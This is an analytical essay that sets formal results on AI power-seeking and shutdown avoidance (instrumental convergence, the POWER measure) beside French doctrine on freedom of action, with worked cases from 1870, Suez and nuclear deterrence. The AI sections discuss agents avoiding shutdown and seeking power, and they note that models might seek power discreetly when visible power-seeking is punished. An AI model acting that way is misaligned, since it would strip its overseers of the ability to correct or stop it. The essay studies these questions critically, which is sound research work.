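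Training also rules out many goals, because an agent that pursued them would have behaved badly during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what the remaining goals have in common. They use the game CoinRun, in which designers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end fitted the training equally well. When the designers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

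More generally, swapping rewards among states that the agent never visited in training does not change its behaviour in training, so all these variants are compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If carrying on gives it access to $n$ states that it can keep returning to, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

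Their stated assumptions are that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. If rewards could be negative, the agent might well prefer shutdown to carrying on. The most important assumption is that the agent's goal is a random draw from all those compatible with training. CoinRun itself gives some reason to doubt this, because the agent there learned a wrong goal that was closely related to the right one, and a random draw would usually have produced something much stranger.

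### Objections and replies

The most detailed critique comes from the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
3. Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

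Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that it does not follow from the others. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent will pursue something just because it is useful. But it is reassuring about AI only if AI systems also have values that compete with the pursuit of power, which is what the two sides disagree about.

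Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem itself. One is that it mainly concerns shutdown. Avoiding shutdown makes a dangerous system harder to stop, but a system that avoids shutdown is not necessarily dangerous to begin with.

Thorstad also objects with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the system could do outside. By the theorem's own reasoning, most goals then favour going to Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make AI safe. This reasoning could fail only if a clever system would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but it leaves unclear why we can learn anything about shutdown by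 counting states.

This seems to be his strongest objection, because it shows that the result depends on how finely a modeller divides up the world. A defender could reply that people give AI systems tasks in the outside world, and that hardly any of these tasks require telling one kind of sheep-counting from another. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few such assumptions.

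Thorstad's last objection is that we can infer little about the values an AI will learn from reasonably good training by counting the harmful things it could do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a variant of him who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most variants favour some crime, but this does not make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection because their variants all fit the training equally well, but they still have to assume that the AI's values are drawn at random from those variants.

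Tarsney and Thorstad report that Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that random desires would bias an agent towards some choices without guaranteeing them. One such bias is towards choices that leave more choices later, but he doubts that it would lead an AI to disempower humans, since this could close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. He also warns that if power simply means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then the claim that power is useful is true by definition and uninteresting.

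Tarsney tries to defend part of the argument. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even run some risk to get it. Survival usually expands the set, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it.

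The Dreamland trick does not work against this version, because Dreamland does not offer the outcomes available outside it. The result applies to few real choices, though, because most of them rule out some outcomes. Tarsney also looks for looser comparisons, but he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose when we know so little about their goals.

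He thinks the argument is most informative when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt an agent with almost any goal, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. The argument is much less informative in a world where many agents limit each other and seeking power is dangerous. This is a fair assessment, and it means we cannot use instrumental convergence to decide how worried to be until we know how easily one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

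### Evidence from AI systems

None of these theorems establishes how an actual language model behaves. A revised version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. The convergence argument predicts this result, but the evidence is limited because games often give points for gaining power. The models may have learned that power raises their score in those games rather than that it helps with goals in general. The paper also warns that punishing visible power-seeking could reward systems that seek power discreetly.

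In a small test, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best available, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models are less likely than simpler systems to pursue a badly specified goal to a terrible conclusion.

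That is some evidence about what the model understands. However, Turner had already argued in his dissertation that an AI may know what people want and still do something else, because its actions depend on what it optimises for. We cannot determine which of them is right from a conversation about an imaginary case. A better test would give the model a task, the means to do harm and a reason to expect that harm would help.

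Tarsney's 2025 paper and Thorstad's 2026 paper improved the arguments much more than the evidence. Neither reports a controlled experiment on power-seeking, though other papers may. An experiment in which one model resists shutdown would show that such behaviour is possible, but the theorems are about how common it is across many goals. To test that, researchers could train many agents that do equally well in training but have learned different goals, offer each a way to avoid shutdown in a new situation, and count how many take it.

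### No sign of French influence

Turner and colleagues take their definition of power from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They do not cite Foch, Beaufre or Poirier, and neither do the papers by Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar, and Thorstad. Four papers are a small sample, and others in the field may have cited the French writers, but for now there is no evidence that either idea influenced the other.

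The most obvious difference between the two concepts is that French freedom of action is usually freedom to act despite an enemy, whereas POWER treats everyone else as part of the environment. They can also give different results for the same case. A general who has committed every soldier to one unstoppable attack has all the freedom that Beaufre's derivation requires, but he has little POWER because he can no longer do anything else.

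The mathematics distinguishes more clearly than Foch does between the options an agent has and the options it knows how to reach. POWER assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice, so by this measure anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, based on the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five end states. If the rewards are evenly spread, an agent that moves at random has a POWER of 0.5, one that knows how to reach three of the end states has 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five has 0.83.

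The second version also fits Garibaldi at Dijon, who could have marched away but believed he could not. Kettler's attacks greatly reduced his POWER in this second sense, though they hardly changed it in the ordinary sense.

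## Whether freedom of action means anything apart from an aim

One can calculate an agent's POWER without knowing what it wants, because the formula averages over many possible goals. Freedom of action is harder to separate from a goal, because it is the ability to carry out one's will, and a will is always a will to do something. All the guidance in the French principle may therefore come from the aim, in which case an officer who already has a clear aim learns nothing from the advice to stay free.

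### Lists that start with the aim

British and American soldiers put the aim first. The objective heads the British list of 1920, the American list of 1949 and a list that the American admiral Henry Eccles published in 1965. This agreement counts for less because the two armies did not come to their views independently. Alger traces the first American list, of 1921, to the British one, which reached the United States through lectures at the army's staff college.

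The argument for putting the aim first is stronger than the evidence from the lists of principles. Most of the other principles make little sense without an aim. A commander cannot concentrate at the decisive point unless he knows what he wants to decide, and he cannot spare troops from secondary tasks unless he knows which task is the main one. The same is true of freedom of action. A column may be free to go south but not east, and there is no further fact about whether it is free in general.

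Foch comes close to accepting this. When he has his students plan a march to the town of Bitche, he tells them that nothing must deter them from that purpose. The places along the way matter only if they help or hinder the march, and a road through a gap in the hills "does not exist tactically" unless the enemy uses it. A British instructor could have taught the same lesson under the heading of maintaining the objective.

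The British heading is also incomplete, because it covers sticking to an objective but not choosing one. Alger records that John Keegan, who taught military history at Sandhurst, the British military academy, complained in 1961 that the meaning of the listed principles was obscure, among other faults. Still, putting an aim at the top of the list makes clear that the remaining principles are about means.

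### "Free; that is, victorious"

Foch's wording makes the principle of freedom of action look emptier than it needs to be. He urges officers to safeguard their freedom so that they finish an operation "free; that is, victorious", and not "ruled; that is, vanquished." If "free" means the same as "victorious", the principle is circular and no campaign could count against it, because a historian can always say that the losing army lost its freedom at some point.

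The best reply is that an officer can check his freedom of action while the result is still unknown. He can count the usable roads, ask his cavalry how far away the enemy is, and see whether he has any troops in between. Freedom at the end of a war may be just another name for victory, but the claim that armies with more freedom beforehand usually do better might turn out to be false, so it has some content.

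Foch sometimes uses the term in this way. He contrasts Bonaparte's army of 1796, which could act in three directions, with the French Fifth Corps of 1870, which needed to act in only one but could not. Both judgements concern what a force could do before it fought, regardless of who won. The Fifth Corps, his longest example of lost freedom, is a good test of the reply.

### Failly's Fifth Corps, 4 to 6 August 1870

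At the start of August 1870 the main French army was in Lorraine, around Metz, and Marshal MacMahon commanded a smaller force in Alsace. General de Failly's Fifth Corps, 30,000 men according to Wawro's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2003), linked the two. One of its three divisions was at Bitche, and the other two were further west, in and around Sarreguemines.

On 4 August the Germans crushed one of MacMahon's divisions at Wissembourg. That evening, according to Foch, headquarters in Metz ordered Failly to support the division at Bitche with his other two, which meant assembling the whole corps there. One division set out and covered four miles before it camped. Failly kept the rest where they were because German patrols had been appearing along the frontier for several days and he did not want to leave Sarreguemines unguarded. By the following night his corps was in four places:

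| Part of the corps | What it did on 5 August | Where it spent the night |
|---|---|---|
| Lespart's division | Stayed where it was | Bitche |
| Goze's division | Took all day to march 14 miles | Fremdenberg, two miles short of Bitche |
| Maussion's brigade and the reserve artillery | Stopped at noon because of an alarm | Rohrbach, under arms |
| Lapasset's brigade and the supply column | Waited for another corps to relieve it | Sarreguemines |

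At Rohrbach, Maussion's skirmishers opened fire on approaching troops they took for the enemy, then found that they were a French cavalry regiment with some French infantry. The brigade stayed there anyway, and Failly approved. His corps was now spread over 22 miles.

At eight that evening MacMahon, who had been given command of the corps that day, telegraphed Failly to bring all of it to Reichshoffen as soon as possible. He expected a battle nearby, at Froeschwiller. Failly answered at three in the morning that he could send only Lespart's division on the 6th. Goze would get most of the way on the 7th, Maussion would reach Bitche that same day, and Lapasset was cut off.

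Lespart did not leave Bitche until half past seven, because frightened peasants had brought rumours. He had no flank guard, and many paths joined his road from the left, so the column halted at every crossroads while cavalry, and often infantry, searched the country ahead. He took nine and a half hours to cover 14 miles. When he reached the heights above Niederbronn at five in the afternoon, MacMahon's beaten army was pouring through the town below. One of Lespart's brigades then had to retreat nearly sixty miles in thirty-six hours.

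Foch points out that Sarreguemines was only 33 miles from Reichshoffen, that Failly had three days, and that his corps met no enemy on the way. The last claim needs qualifying, since Foch himself mentions the patrols and says that German cavalry had cut the railway. But no enemy force blocked a road that the corps needed.

### What the case shows about circularity

If freedom only means that nothing stands in the way, Failly had plenty of it on the evening of 4 August and still missed the battle. Staying free in that sense is therefore not the same as winning.

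Foch uses a more demanding definition, under which a force is free if it could carry out its task even if the enemy appeared. The Fifth Corps failed this test from the start. An observer could have seen this on the 4th or 5th, because nothing covered the flank of the marching columns. Foch argues that if a single German battalion had attacked at a crossroads, Lespart would have had to fight on the road he was using and would not have arrived at all.

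The missing flank guard also helps explain why Lespart was late even though no enemy came. Troops posted further out could have watched the side roads while the column kept moving. Without them, the column had to stop and watch the roads itself. The guard's absence was visible beforehand and contributed to the delay through steps we can trace, so this is a causal claim that could have been wrong. The reply to the charge of circularity therefore succeeds, provided that "free" describes the state of a force before the event.

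It is much weaker against the argument that the aim comes first. Foch reports that Lespart's tired troops deployed across the road, and that the Prussians stopped when they saw them and did not go beyond Niederbronn. He then calls the troops useless because they came too late for the battle. They could not help win it, but they were quite useful for covering the retreat. Whether the division had kept enough freedom of action depends on which of these it was supposed to do.

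The same is true of the troops at Sarreguemines. Foch tells his students not to think "in the least" about the Prussians who were threatening General Frossard, who commanded the neighbouring corps to the west. Those Prussians attacked and beat Frossard at Spicheren on 6 August, the day of MacMahon's defeat. Failly had heard on the 5th that a Prussian corps was facing Frossard, so he had reason to fear for that side, even though his orders sent him the other way. A brigade at Sarreguemines was badly placed to help MacMahon, but not obviously badly placed to help Frossard. Failly's corps took no part in either battle.

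### Three roads to Bitche

Foch works out in detail how the corps could have obeyed. He finds three roads from Sarreguemines to Bitche and gives each a different use.

| Road | Length | Use in Foch's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Through Rohrbach | 18 miles | Too near the frontier for the main body, so the flank guard holds its crossroads |
| Through Rahling and Lemberg | 24 miles | The main body |
| Through Saar-Union and Lemberg | 30 miles | Supply wagons |

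The flank guard is a brigade with three batteries and a cavalry regiment. It does not have to guard the frontier, only to reach each crossroads before the enemy does and stay until the main body is safe. How long it must stay follows from a simple comparison, which Foch uses without writing it as a formula:

$$L \le D$$

$L$ is the length of column that still has to pass a given point on the main body's road, and $D$ is the distance an enemy at the crossroads would have to march to reach that point. Both sides march at about two and a half miles an hour, so if $L$ is no greater than $D$, the enemy arrives after the last man has gone.

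On 5 August, for example, the column is ten miles long and passes through Rahling, five miles from the crossroads at Rohrbach. The flank guard has to hold Rohrbach until only five miles of the column still have to pass Rahling. The head of the column reaches Rahling at half past six, and half the column has passed by half past eight. The flank guard can leave an hour earlier if its cavalry reports at half past seven that there is no enemy at Bettwiller, an hour's march beyond Rohrbach.

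This is about as close as Foch comes to measuring freedom of action. An officer with a map and a watch could check it without knowing who won the battle, but he would need to know where the column was going. Rahling matters only because the main body has to pass through it on the way to Bitche. If headquarters at Metz had ordered the corps west to join Frossard, a flank guard at the same crossroads would not have protected it.

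In the next chapter Foch tests the plan against an imaginary German division that sets out at five in the morning to cut the road at Enchenberg. The last of the French column leaves Enchenberg at one in the afternoon. The flank guard therefore has to keep the Germans from leaving the village of Petit-Rederching before half past eleven, or hold them closer to the road until half past twelve. Its commander occupies a series of positions, using only part of his force in each, to make the Germans spend time deploying. Foch estimates that the first position falls at about half past eleven and that the Germans cannot attack the last one until after one o'clock. Anyone who did not know the flank guard's task would think it had lost, because it gives ground all morning, but it succeeds completely.

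Foch's plan has little time to spare, and he decided the moves of both sides. It would also have been hard on the troops. Failly's order arrived in the evening, yet the head of the column has to march about nine miles before it camps. MacMahon's telegram left at eight the next evening, and Foch suggests that Lespart's division could then have marched another nine miles. The 33 miles he holds against Failly include the direct road to Bitche, which he considers too dangerous for the main body. By the road he prefers, the distance to Reichshoffen is about 39 miles. A fit, well-trained corps might have managed this and had its last troops in Reichshoffen by half past one on the 6th, as Foch calculates, but it is less clear that Failly's corps could have.

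### Later historians on Failly

Foch says outright that the Fifth Corps was to blame for the defeat. Wawro mostly blames headquarters at Metz, which he says forgot the corps in the confusion of 4 August and left it at Sarreguemines without orders. In his view, this oversight doomed MacMahon two days later. He thinks that by the 6th Failly was too far away to help much.

The two accounts of the 4th are hard to reconcile. Foch quotes the order and says that Goze's division marched that evening, so headquarters probably sent something, though perhaps late. Their views of the 6th are easier to combine. Failly was too far away by then, but largely because he had not brought his corps together on the 5th. Theatrum Belli's *6 août 1870, le premier sang (bataille de Froeschwiller-Woerth)* takes a position between them, attributing the missing reinforcements to poor coordination between the French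 corps.

It is also uncertain how much difference Failly could have made. Wawro counts 88,000 Germans in action against MacMahon's 50,000 by early afternoon, so another 30,000 men would nearly have evened the numbers. Even after its late start, Lespart's division alone, perhaps a third of that number, could have arrived at one o'clock if it had marched at the pace Foch expected. But by then the Prussians were already moving around the French right flank, and their artillery was doing most of the damage.

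Luck also played a part. The German commanders had planned to fight on 7 August, and Wawro thinks Failly might have reinforced MacMahon if they had waited until then. But by Failly's own timetable, the extra day would have brought only Lespart to Reichshoffen and Goze to within six miles of it.

Failly seems to deserve the blame for 5 August, and headquarters much of the blame for what came before. Foch concedes that Failly was typical of the French army of his time. He attributes Failly's trouble on the 4th to disobedience, but if Wawro is right that Failly had no orders at first, the trouble was that he had no aim to use his freedom for. He did what a cautious man might do in that position and left some troops at every place that might turn out to matter.

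### When the aim is uncertain

Whether that was sensible depends on how freedom is measured, and the choice of measure can reverse which of two commanders ranks as freer. For example, two commanders might each have three roads. The first commander's roads all lead to town A, while the second has one road each to towns A, B and C. Each road is open with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and each commander learns which roads are open before he sets off.

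If the order is to reach town A, the commander with three roads to it fails only if all three are closed:

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

The other commander has only one road to A, so his chance is 0.6. Now suppose the order has not come yet and is equally likely to name any of the three towns. The commander whose roads all lead to A can obey only if the order names A, so his chance drops to a third of 0.936, or 0.31. The other commander still has a chance of 0.6, whichever town it names.

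| Position | Aim is town A | Aim is A, B or C with equal chance | At least one road is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three roads to A | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| One road to each of A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The last column measures freedom without considering aims. Both commanders have three roads and the same chance of being able to go somewhere, so by this measure they are equally free. When we consider where each needs to go, one is much better placed.

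POWER belongs with the middle column. Its goals usually assign a reward to each town instead of specifying a single town to reach, but the ranking here stays the same. If each town's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and staying put has a reward of 0, the commander with three roads to A has an expected reward of 0.47, and the other has 0.59. The gap is narrower because a commander who cannot reach the best town may still reach the second best.

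So POWER does not remove the aim. It replaces one aim with a set of aims and a weight for each, and the answer depends on the weights. Let $q$ be the probability that the order will name A. The commander with three roads to A is better placed when

$$0.936\,q > 0.6$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 0.64. Someone who is two-thirds sure of the destination should prefer the three roads to A, while someone who is only half sure should prefer the three towns. They can agree on every fact about the roads and still disagree about which position gives more freedom.

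As in Tarsney's comparison of positions, two commanders' freedom of action can be ranked without specifying an aim only when one can do everything the other can and more, for example when he has two roads to each town and the other has one. If each can do something the other can't, ranking them requires an aim or a set of weights.

The 0.94 for the three roads to A is also too high, because real roads are rarely independent. The same German division might well have threatened both the 18-mile and the 24-mile road to Bitche. If all three roads always open or close together, having three is no better than having one, and the figure drops to 0.6.

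Foch used both kinds of freedom without distinguishing them. In 1796 Bonaparte commanded the army and could still choose where to strike, but he did not yet know where the Austrians would come from, so the ability to act in three directions was useful to him. It is of little use to a subordinate who has been told where to go. Foch in effect criticized Failly for keeping the freedom suited to a commander-in-chief when he needed the kind that would help him carry out an order.

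Failly could have answered that his orders changed. He was ordered to Bitche on the 4th and to Reichshoffen on the evening of the 5th. Early on the 6th, Wawro reports, MacMahon told him to prepare for one of two attacks, depending on what the Germans did. This was a fair reason to keep some options open, but it does not justify the ones he kept. Bitche was on the way to Reichshoffen, so assembling the corps there would have carried out his existing order and prepared him for the next one. Leaving a brigade at Sarreguemines made sense only if he thought Metz was quite likely to redirect him to Frossard.

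## Whether one side's freedom is the other side's loss

In the example of the two commanders, chance decided which roads were open. A real enemy chooses which road to close, and he will close the one his opponent most wants if he can find out which it is. The basic POWER measure leaves this out because it treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Beaufre built his theory on an opponent who also chooses, but he makes freedom sound like a fixed stock divided between the two sides, so that whatever one gains the other must lose.

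### Blocking one of three objectives

Suppose an attacker can seize any one of three objectives. Their values to him are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A defender can block one of them, and the attacker sees which one before he chooses.

| What the defender does | What the attacker gets | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Best of three | 0.75 |
| Blocks one at random | Best of two | 0.67 |
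| Blocks the attacker's favourite | Second best of three | 0.50 |

A blind block costs the attacker 0.08. A defender who knows the attacker's preference costs him another 0.17, so that is what hiding his intention is worth. If the defender picks out the favourite with probability $p$, the attacker expects

$$0.75 - 0.25\,p$$

If the defender guesses at random, $p$ is one third. A successful feint, one of Beaufre's fencing moves, reduces $p$ to zero, and the attacker then does as well as if he were unopposed.

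The attacker's gain also depends on when each side commits itself. Suppose the objectives are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, both sides know this, and both must commit themselves at the same moment. The attacker gets nothing if he chooses the objective the defender is guarding. If he always chose the most valuable one, the defender would always guard it, so his best plan is to choose unpredictably, going for the most valuable objective 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The defender's best plan is to guard the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. The attacker then expects 0.3. If he could wait until the defender had committed himself, he would get 0.5.

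These differences come from what the defender knows and who has to commit first. The attacker starts with the same three objectives in every version, so counting his options would not reveal the differences. In Foch's account of 1796, the Austrians moved first and did not know where Bonaparte would strike, so he had both advantages.

### POWER with several agents

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout 2021) extended the measure to situations where other people choose too. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner published it under those pen names in March 2021. Turner had first thought of defining power as the ability to enforce your will against the best efforts of everyone else, which is very close to Foch's freedom of action. He decided that this was not quite right, likely in part because most other people are not devoting all their efforts to stopping you.

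The definition they settled on takes the other players as they actually behave:

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the goal of player $i$, $a_i$ is an action open to him, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is how everyone else plays. The function $f_i$ gives his expected reward. His POWER is the highest expected reward he could get for each goal he might have, averaged over those goals, with the others' play held fixed.

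They prove one theorem, about constant-sum games. In these games the players' rewards always add up to the same total $c$, so one player can gain only if another loses. Even here, the players' POWER adds up to at least $c$, and it equals $c$ only if every player is already making the best reply to the others (a Nash equilibrium). This is because each player's POWER is what his best reply would earn, which cannot be less than what he actually earns, and the actual earnings add up to $c$.

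A small game shows how the sum can exceed $c$. An attacker and a defender each choose the north or the south gate of a town. The attacker wins 1 if the defender guards the other gate, and otherwise the defender wins 1, so $c$ is 1.

| How they play | Attacker's POWER | Defender's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose north | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defender always north, attacker tosses a coin | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
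| Both toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row the attacker loses every time, although he could win every time by going south. If he chooses his direction by tossing a coin instead, his own POWER stays at 1 and the defender's falls by half. Stavrianos made the same point in the discussion below the post, writing that playing better does not change your own POWER but reduces your opponents'. So even in a pure conflict, the two sides' freedom in this sense adds up to a fixed total only when neither makes mistakes. When both play badly, they can each have the power to win.

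One reader found the theorem obvious, but Turner replied that he had expected the sum to be constant in every case and had been wrong. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, since nobody is better off for it. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead, which Turner thought would misleadingly turn a changing quantity into a fixed one. Turner is right that the openings exist, but Kokotajlo's worry is serious for anybody applying the measure to war, because an opening that neither general notices will not affect the campaign.

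Stavrianos uses "power-scarcity" for the larger conjecture that in many kinds of games, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. He suspects that this fails completely when all the players want the same thing, because each can then have as much POWER as the game allows. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a measure of how far players' interests agree, which would connect this case with pure conflict, but leaves the general relationship open. One candidate is the covariance of the players' rewards, but it is zero whenever everyone follows a fixed plan, whether they are allies or enemies.

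*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) continued a series of experiments on the cases in between. In an earlier part of the series, two agents representing a human and an AI system move around a nine-cell grid. They can share a cell, so neither can block the other, but each agent's reward depends on both their positions. If their goals are identical, their POWER rises and falls together. The human even has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the middle (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914). If their goals are independent, positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other, with a correlation of about −0.5. This conflict disappears only when the correlation between their goals reaches about 0.2.

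These experiments suggest that two parties can get in each other's way without being enemies, but the set-up makes such interference more likely. The human learns how to behave before the AI arrives and cannot adapt afterwards, while the AI learns the best response to the human. Each also has random preferences about where the other stands, which neighbours with separate interests might not have.

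### The Rhineland, 1936

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany along the French border that treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers. France did not respond with force. Beaufre, then a young officer on the general staff in Paris, blamed France's all-or-nothing army. In *Introducción a la Estrategia*, the Spanish edition of his 1963 book, Beaufre (2002) adds that this showed Hitler how inept the French were, and that he then advanced by leaps until 1939.

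Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland only partly fits the two-sided reading. Once German troops held the territory, France could no longer march in unopposed, and Germany could deal with its eastern neighbours with less fear of an attack from the west. But France had never had a middle option between doing nothing and calling up millions of men, because of the way it had organised its army years earlier. A threat to mobilise on that scale over a strip of German territory was hard to believe, whereas a threat to send a few divisions might have worked.

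Beaufre thought that Hitler's method of small successive gains could work only while each objective seemed minor. When the other powers saw that he was threatening their vital interests, a general war followed. France had lost its freedom of action by 1940 and Germany by 1945, which is further evidence that the two sides were not dividing a fixed amount of it.

Historians dispute Beaufre's claims that a small French force would have been enough and that France did nothing mainly because it lacked one. On the first, later research suggests that the German troops had orders to fall back fighting if the French marched, not to leave, as many older accounts say. In that case a limited operation could have grown into a war. On the second, France had a caretaker government a few weeks before an election, Britain did not want to fight over German soldiers on German soil, and the French high command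 greatly overestimated the German force. Beaufre was surely right that a government with no middle option is in a bad position, but this one might well have declined to use such an option.

### Suez and the exterior manoeuvre

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn. British and French troops had landed and were advancing along the canal when their governments ordered them to stop. The United States opposed the attack and would not support the pound, which was under heavy pressure, until Britain accepted a ceasefire. Beaufre called Suez a tactical victory that ended in a dreadful political failure.

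Egypt lost freedom of action on the battlefield, but the attackers had to leave and Egypt kept the canal. If only two wills had been at work, the attackers should have gained the freedom that Egypt lost. Counting the United States as a third player does not restore the fixed sum, because it did not gain what Britain and France lost. Washington could already put pressure on the pound before the landings, and the attack gave it a reason to do so.

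Beaufre concluded that allies and even neutrals can be decisive, and that a strategist has to judge how much freedom the international situation leaves him. He cited an earlier example, the German invasion of Belgium in 1914, which brought Britain into the war. He thought planners should foresee the political and economic reactions to each step as well as the military ones, and have an answer ready for each. Shurkin reports that Beaufre thought the civilian leaders had neglected diplomacy over Suez, then hesitated too long for the operation to be fast enough to succeed without it.

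Historians question how far either remedy would have helped. President Eisenhower had for months been warning London against using force, so more diplomacy might only have produced a clearer refusal. A faster landing could have put the whole canal in British and French hands before the ceasefire, but they would still have needed American help with money and oil. Historians also disagree about how much the pressure on the pound mattered compared with divisions in the British cabinet, opinion at the United Nations and Soviet threats. France was under less financial pressure and stopped largely because it could not easily continue once Britain had given up. Beaufre had been in command, so he also had a personal reason to blame the politicians.

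At Suez, other countries' pressure saved Egypt when its army could not. Beaufre's exterior manoeuvre is a deliberate attempt to produce this effect, securing one's own freedom and paralysing the adversary's "through a thousand ropes of deterrence", in Shurkin's translation. The weaker side cannot force the enemy's government to stop, so it looks for people who can influence that government. Beaufre mentions sections of public opinion, an allied government and the United Nations. The weaker side then uses propaganda, diplomacy and economic pressure to give these people reasons to object to what the stronger side is doing. Each objection makes some military option riskier, until the stronger side rarely dares to use its many weapons.

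When the stronger side loses freedom of action, that freedom does not pass to the weaker side. If world opinion stops an air force from bombing a guerrilla base, the guerrillas keep their base but still cannot carry out air strikes themselves. They may also lose some freedom, because a movement that relies on foreign sympathy has to avoid shocking its sympathisers. The people who object to the bombing can change sides or lose interest, so neither opponent fully controls how much freedom the manoeuvre takes away.

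Third parties decided the result at Suez, and they fit awkwardly into a theory of two wills. Captain de Laiudie, in a paper for the French staff college, asks whether Beaufre's indirect strategy is still strategy, since it belongs to politics and diplomacy and has little to do with leading armies. He concludes that all strategy is indirect because it is a contest between minds. He may be right, but his conclusion does not explain how to treat third parties.

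### Deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit both opponents' freedom of action. Beaufre wrote that deterrence leaves less and less room for the use of force. The United States had a large nuclear lead twice in the early Cold War but did not exploit it, and he attributed this mainly to uncertainty about what would happen if it did.

Losing an option can nevertheless leave both sides better off. Suppose two states must each decide whether to attack, and each gets the following reward:

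| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Attacking gives each side a better result whatever the other does, so both attack, and each has a POWER of 1. If neither could attack, each would have a POWER of 3. A single agent can never gain POWER by losing an option, because it can always ignore options it does not want, but two opponents can both gain POWER by losing the option to attack, because neither has to fear an attack from the other. Deterrence has the same effect without removing the option. If attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 10, whatever the other side does, both hold back and each again has a POWER of 3.

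The best case for deterrence assumes that nobody makes a mistake. In *Les armements et la paix*, Beaufre (1962) put the risk of accidental war at almost nil. He also thought that both sides would try to limit a nuclear war once it had begun, though he conceded that nobody had experience of one and that no theoretical argument could settle the matter. He wanted governments to have a complete range of responses so that they could answer each incident in proportion to the stakes. More options for one side might then make both safer, because a government that can respond on a small scale does not have to choose between giving way and catastrophe. The danger is that a small nuclear response is also easier to order than a large one.

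Military Strategy Magazine quotes Beaufre as saying that, outside the nuclear field, all powers had "very wide freedom of action", but that the nuclear powers had less of it than the others. If he is right, smaller states gained some freedom from a stalemate that restricted the two largest.

The two largest powers still competed for the freedom of action that remained, and one side's gain could again be the other's loss. Beaufre saw the Cuban crisis of 1962 this way. By putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, the Soviets hoped to gain in months what would have taken years with intercontinental missiles. The Americans reacted firmly but in proportion, and the Soviets gave way. Beaufre called the result a win on points. He could not have known that the Americans, who had publicly promised not to invade Cuba, had also secretly promised to remove their own missiles from Turkey. The bargain was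 possible because each side gave up something that threatened the other.

Beaufre also saw how expensive the competition was. Each generation of weapons was out of date within about five years, and he expected the race to end in war, bankruptcy or an agreement to limit it. In the 1962 article he accepted that almost any truce would be justified if each side could be sure the other was not cheating, but he feared that such assurance was utopian. He therefore recognised that both opponents could gain from an agreement, even though his formula for strategy covers only what they take from each other.

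### When the sum is fixed

Freedom comes closest to a fixed sum when two sides want the same thing, cannot share it, and face nobody else who might interfere. For example, if Foch's flank guard holds the crossroads at Rohrbach for the morning, the Germans cannot march through it. A small battle may consist almost entirely of contests like this, which could be why soldiers find it natural to see one side's freedom as the other's loss.

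Even then, one side may value what changes hands more than the other does. *Zero sum is a misnomer* gives the example of theft, which transfers property without creating any. Game theorists define zero-sum by how much the players value the results, so a theft is not zero-sum if the thief values the property far less than its owner did.

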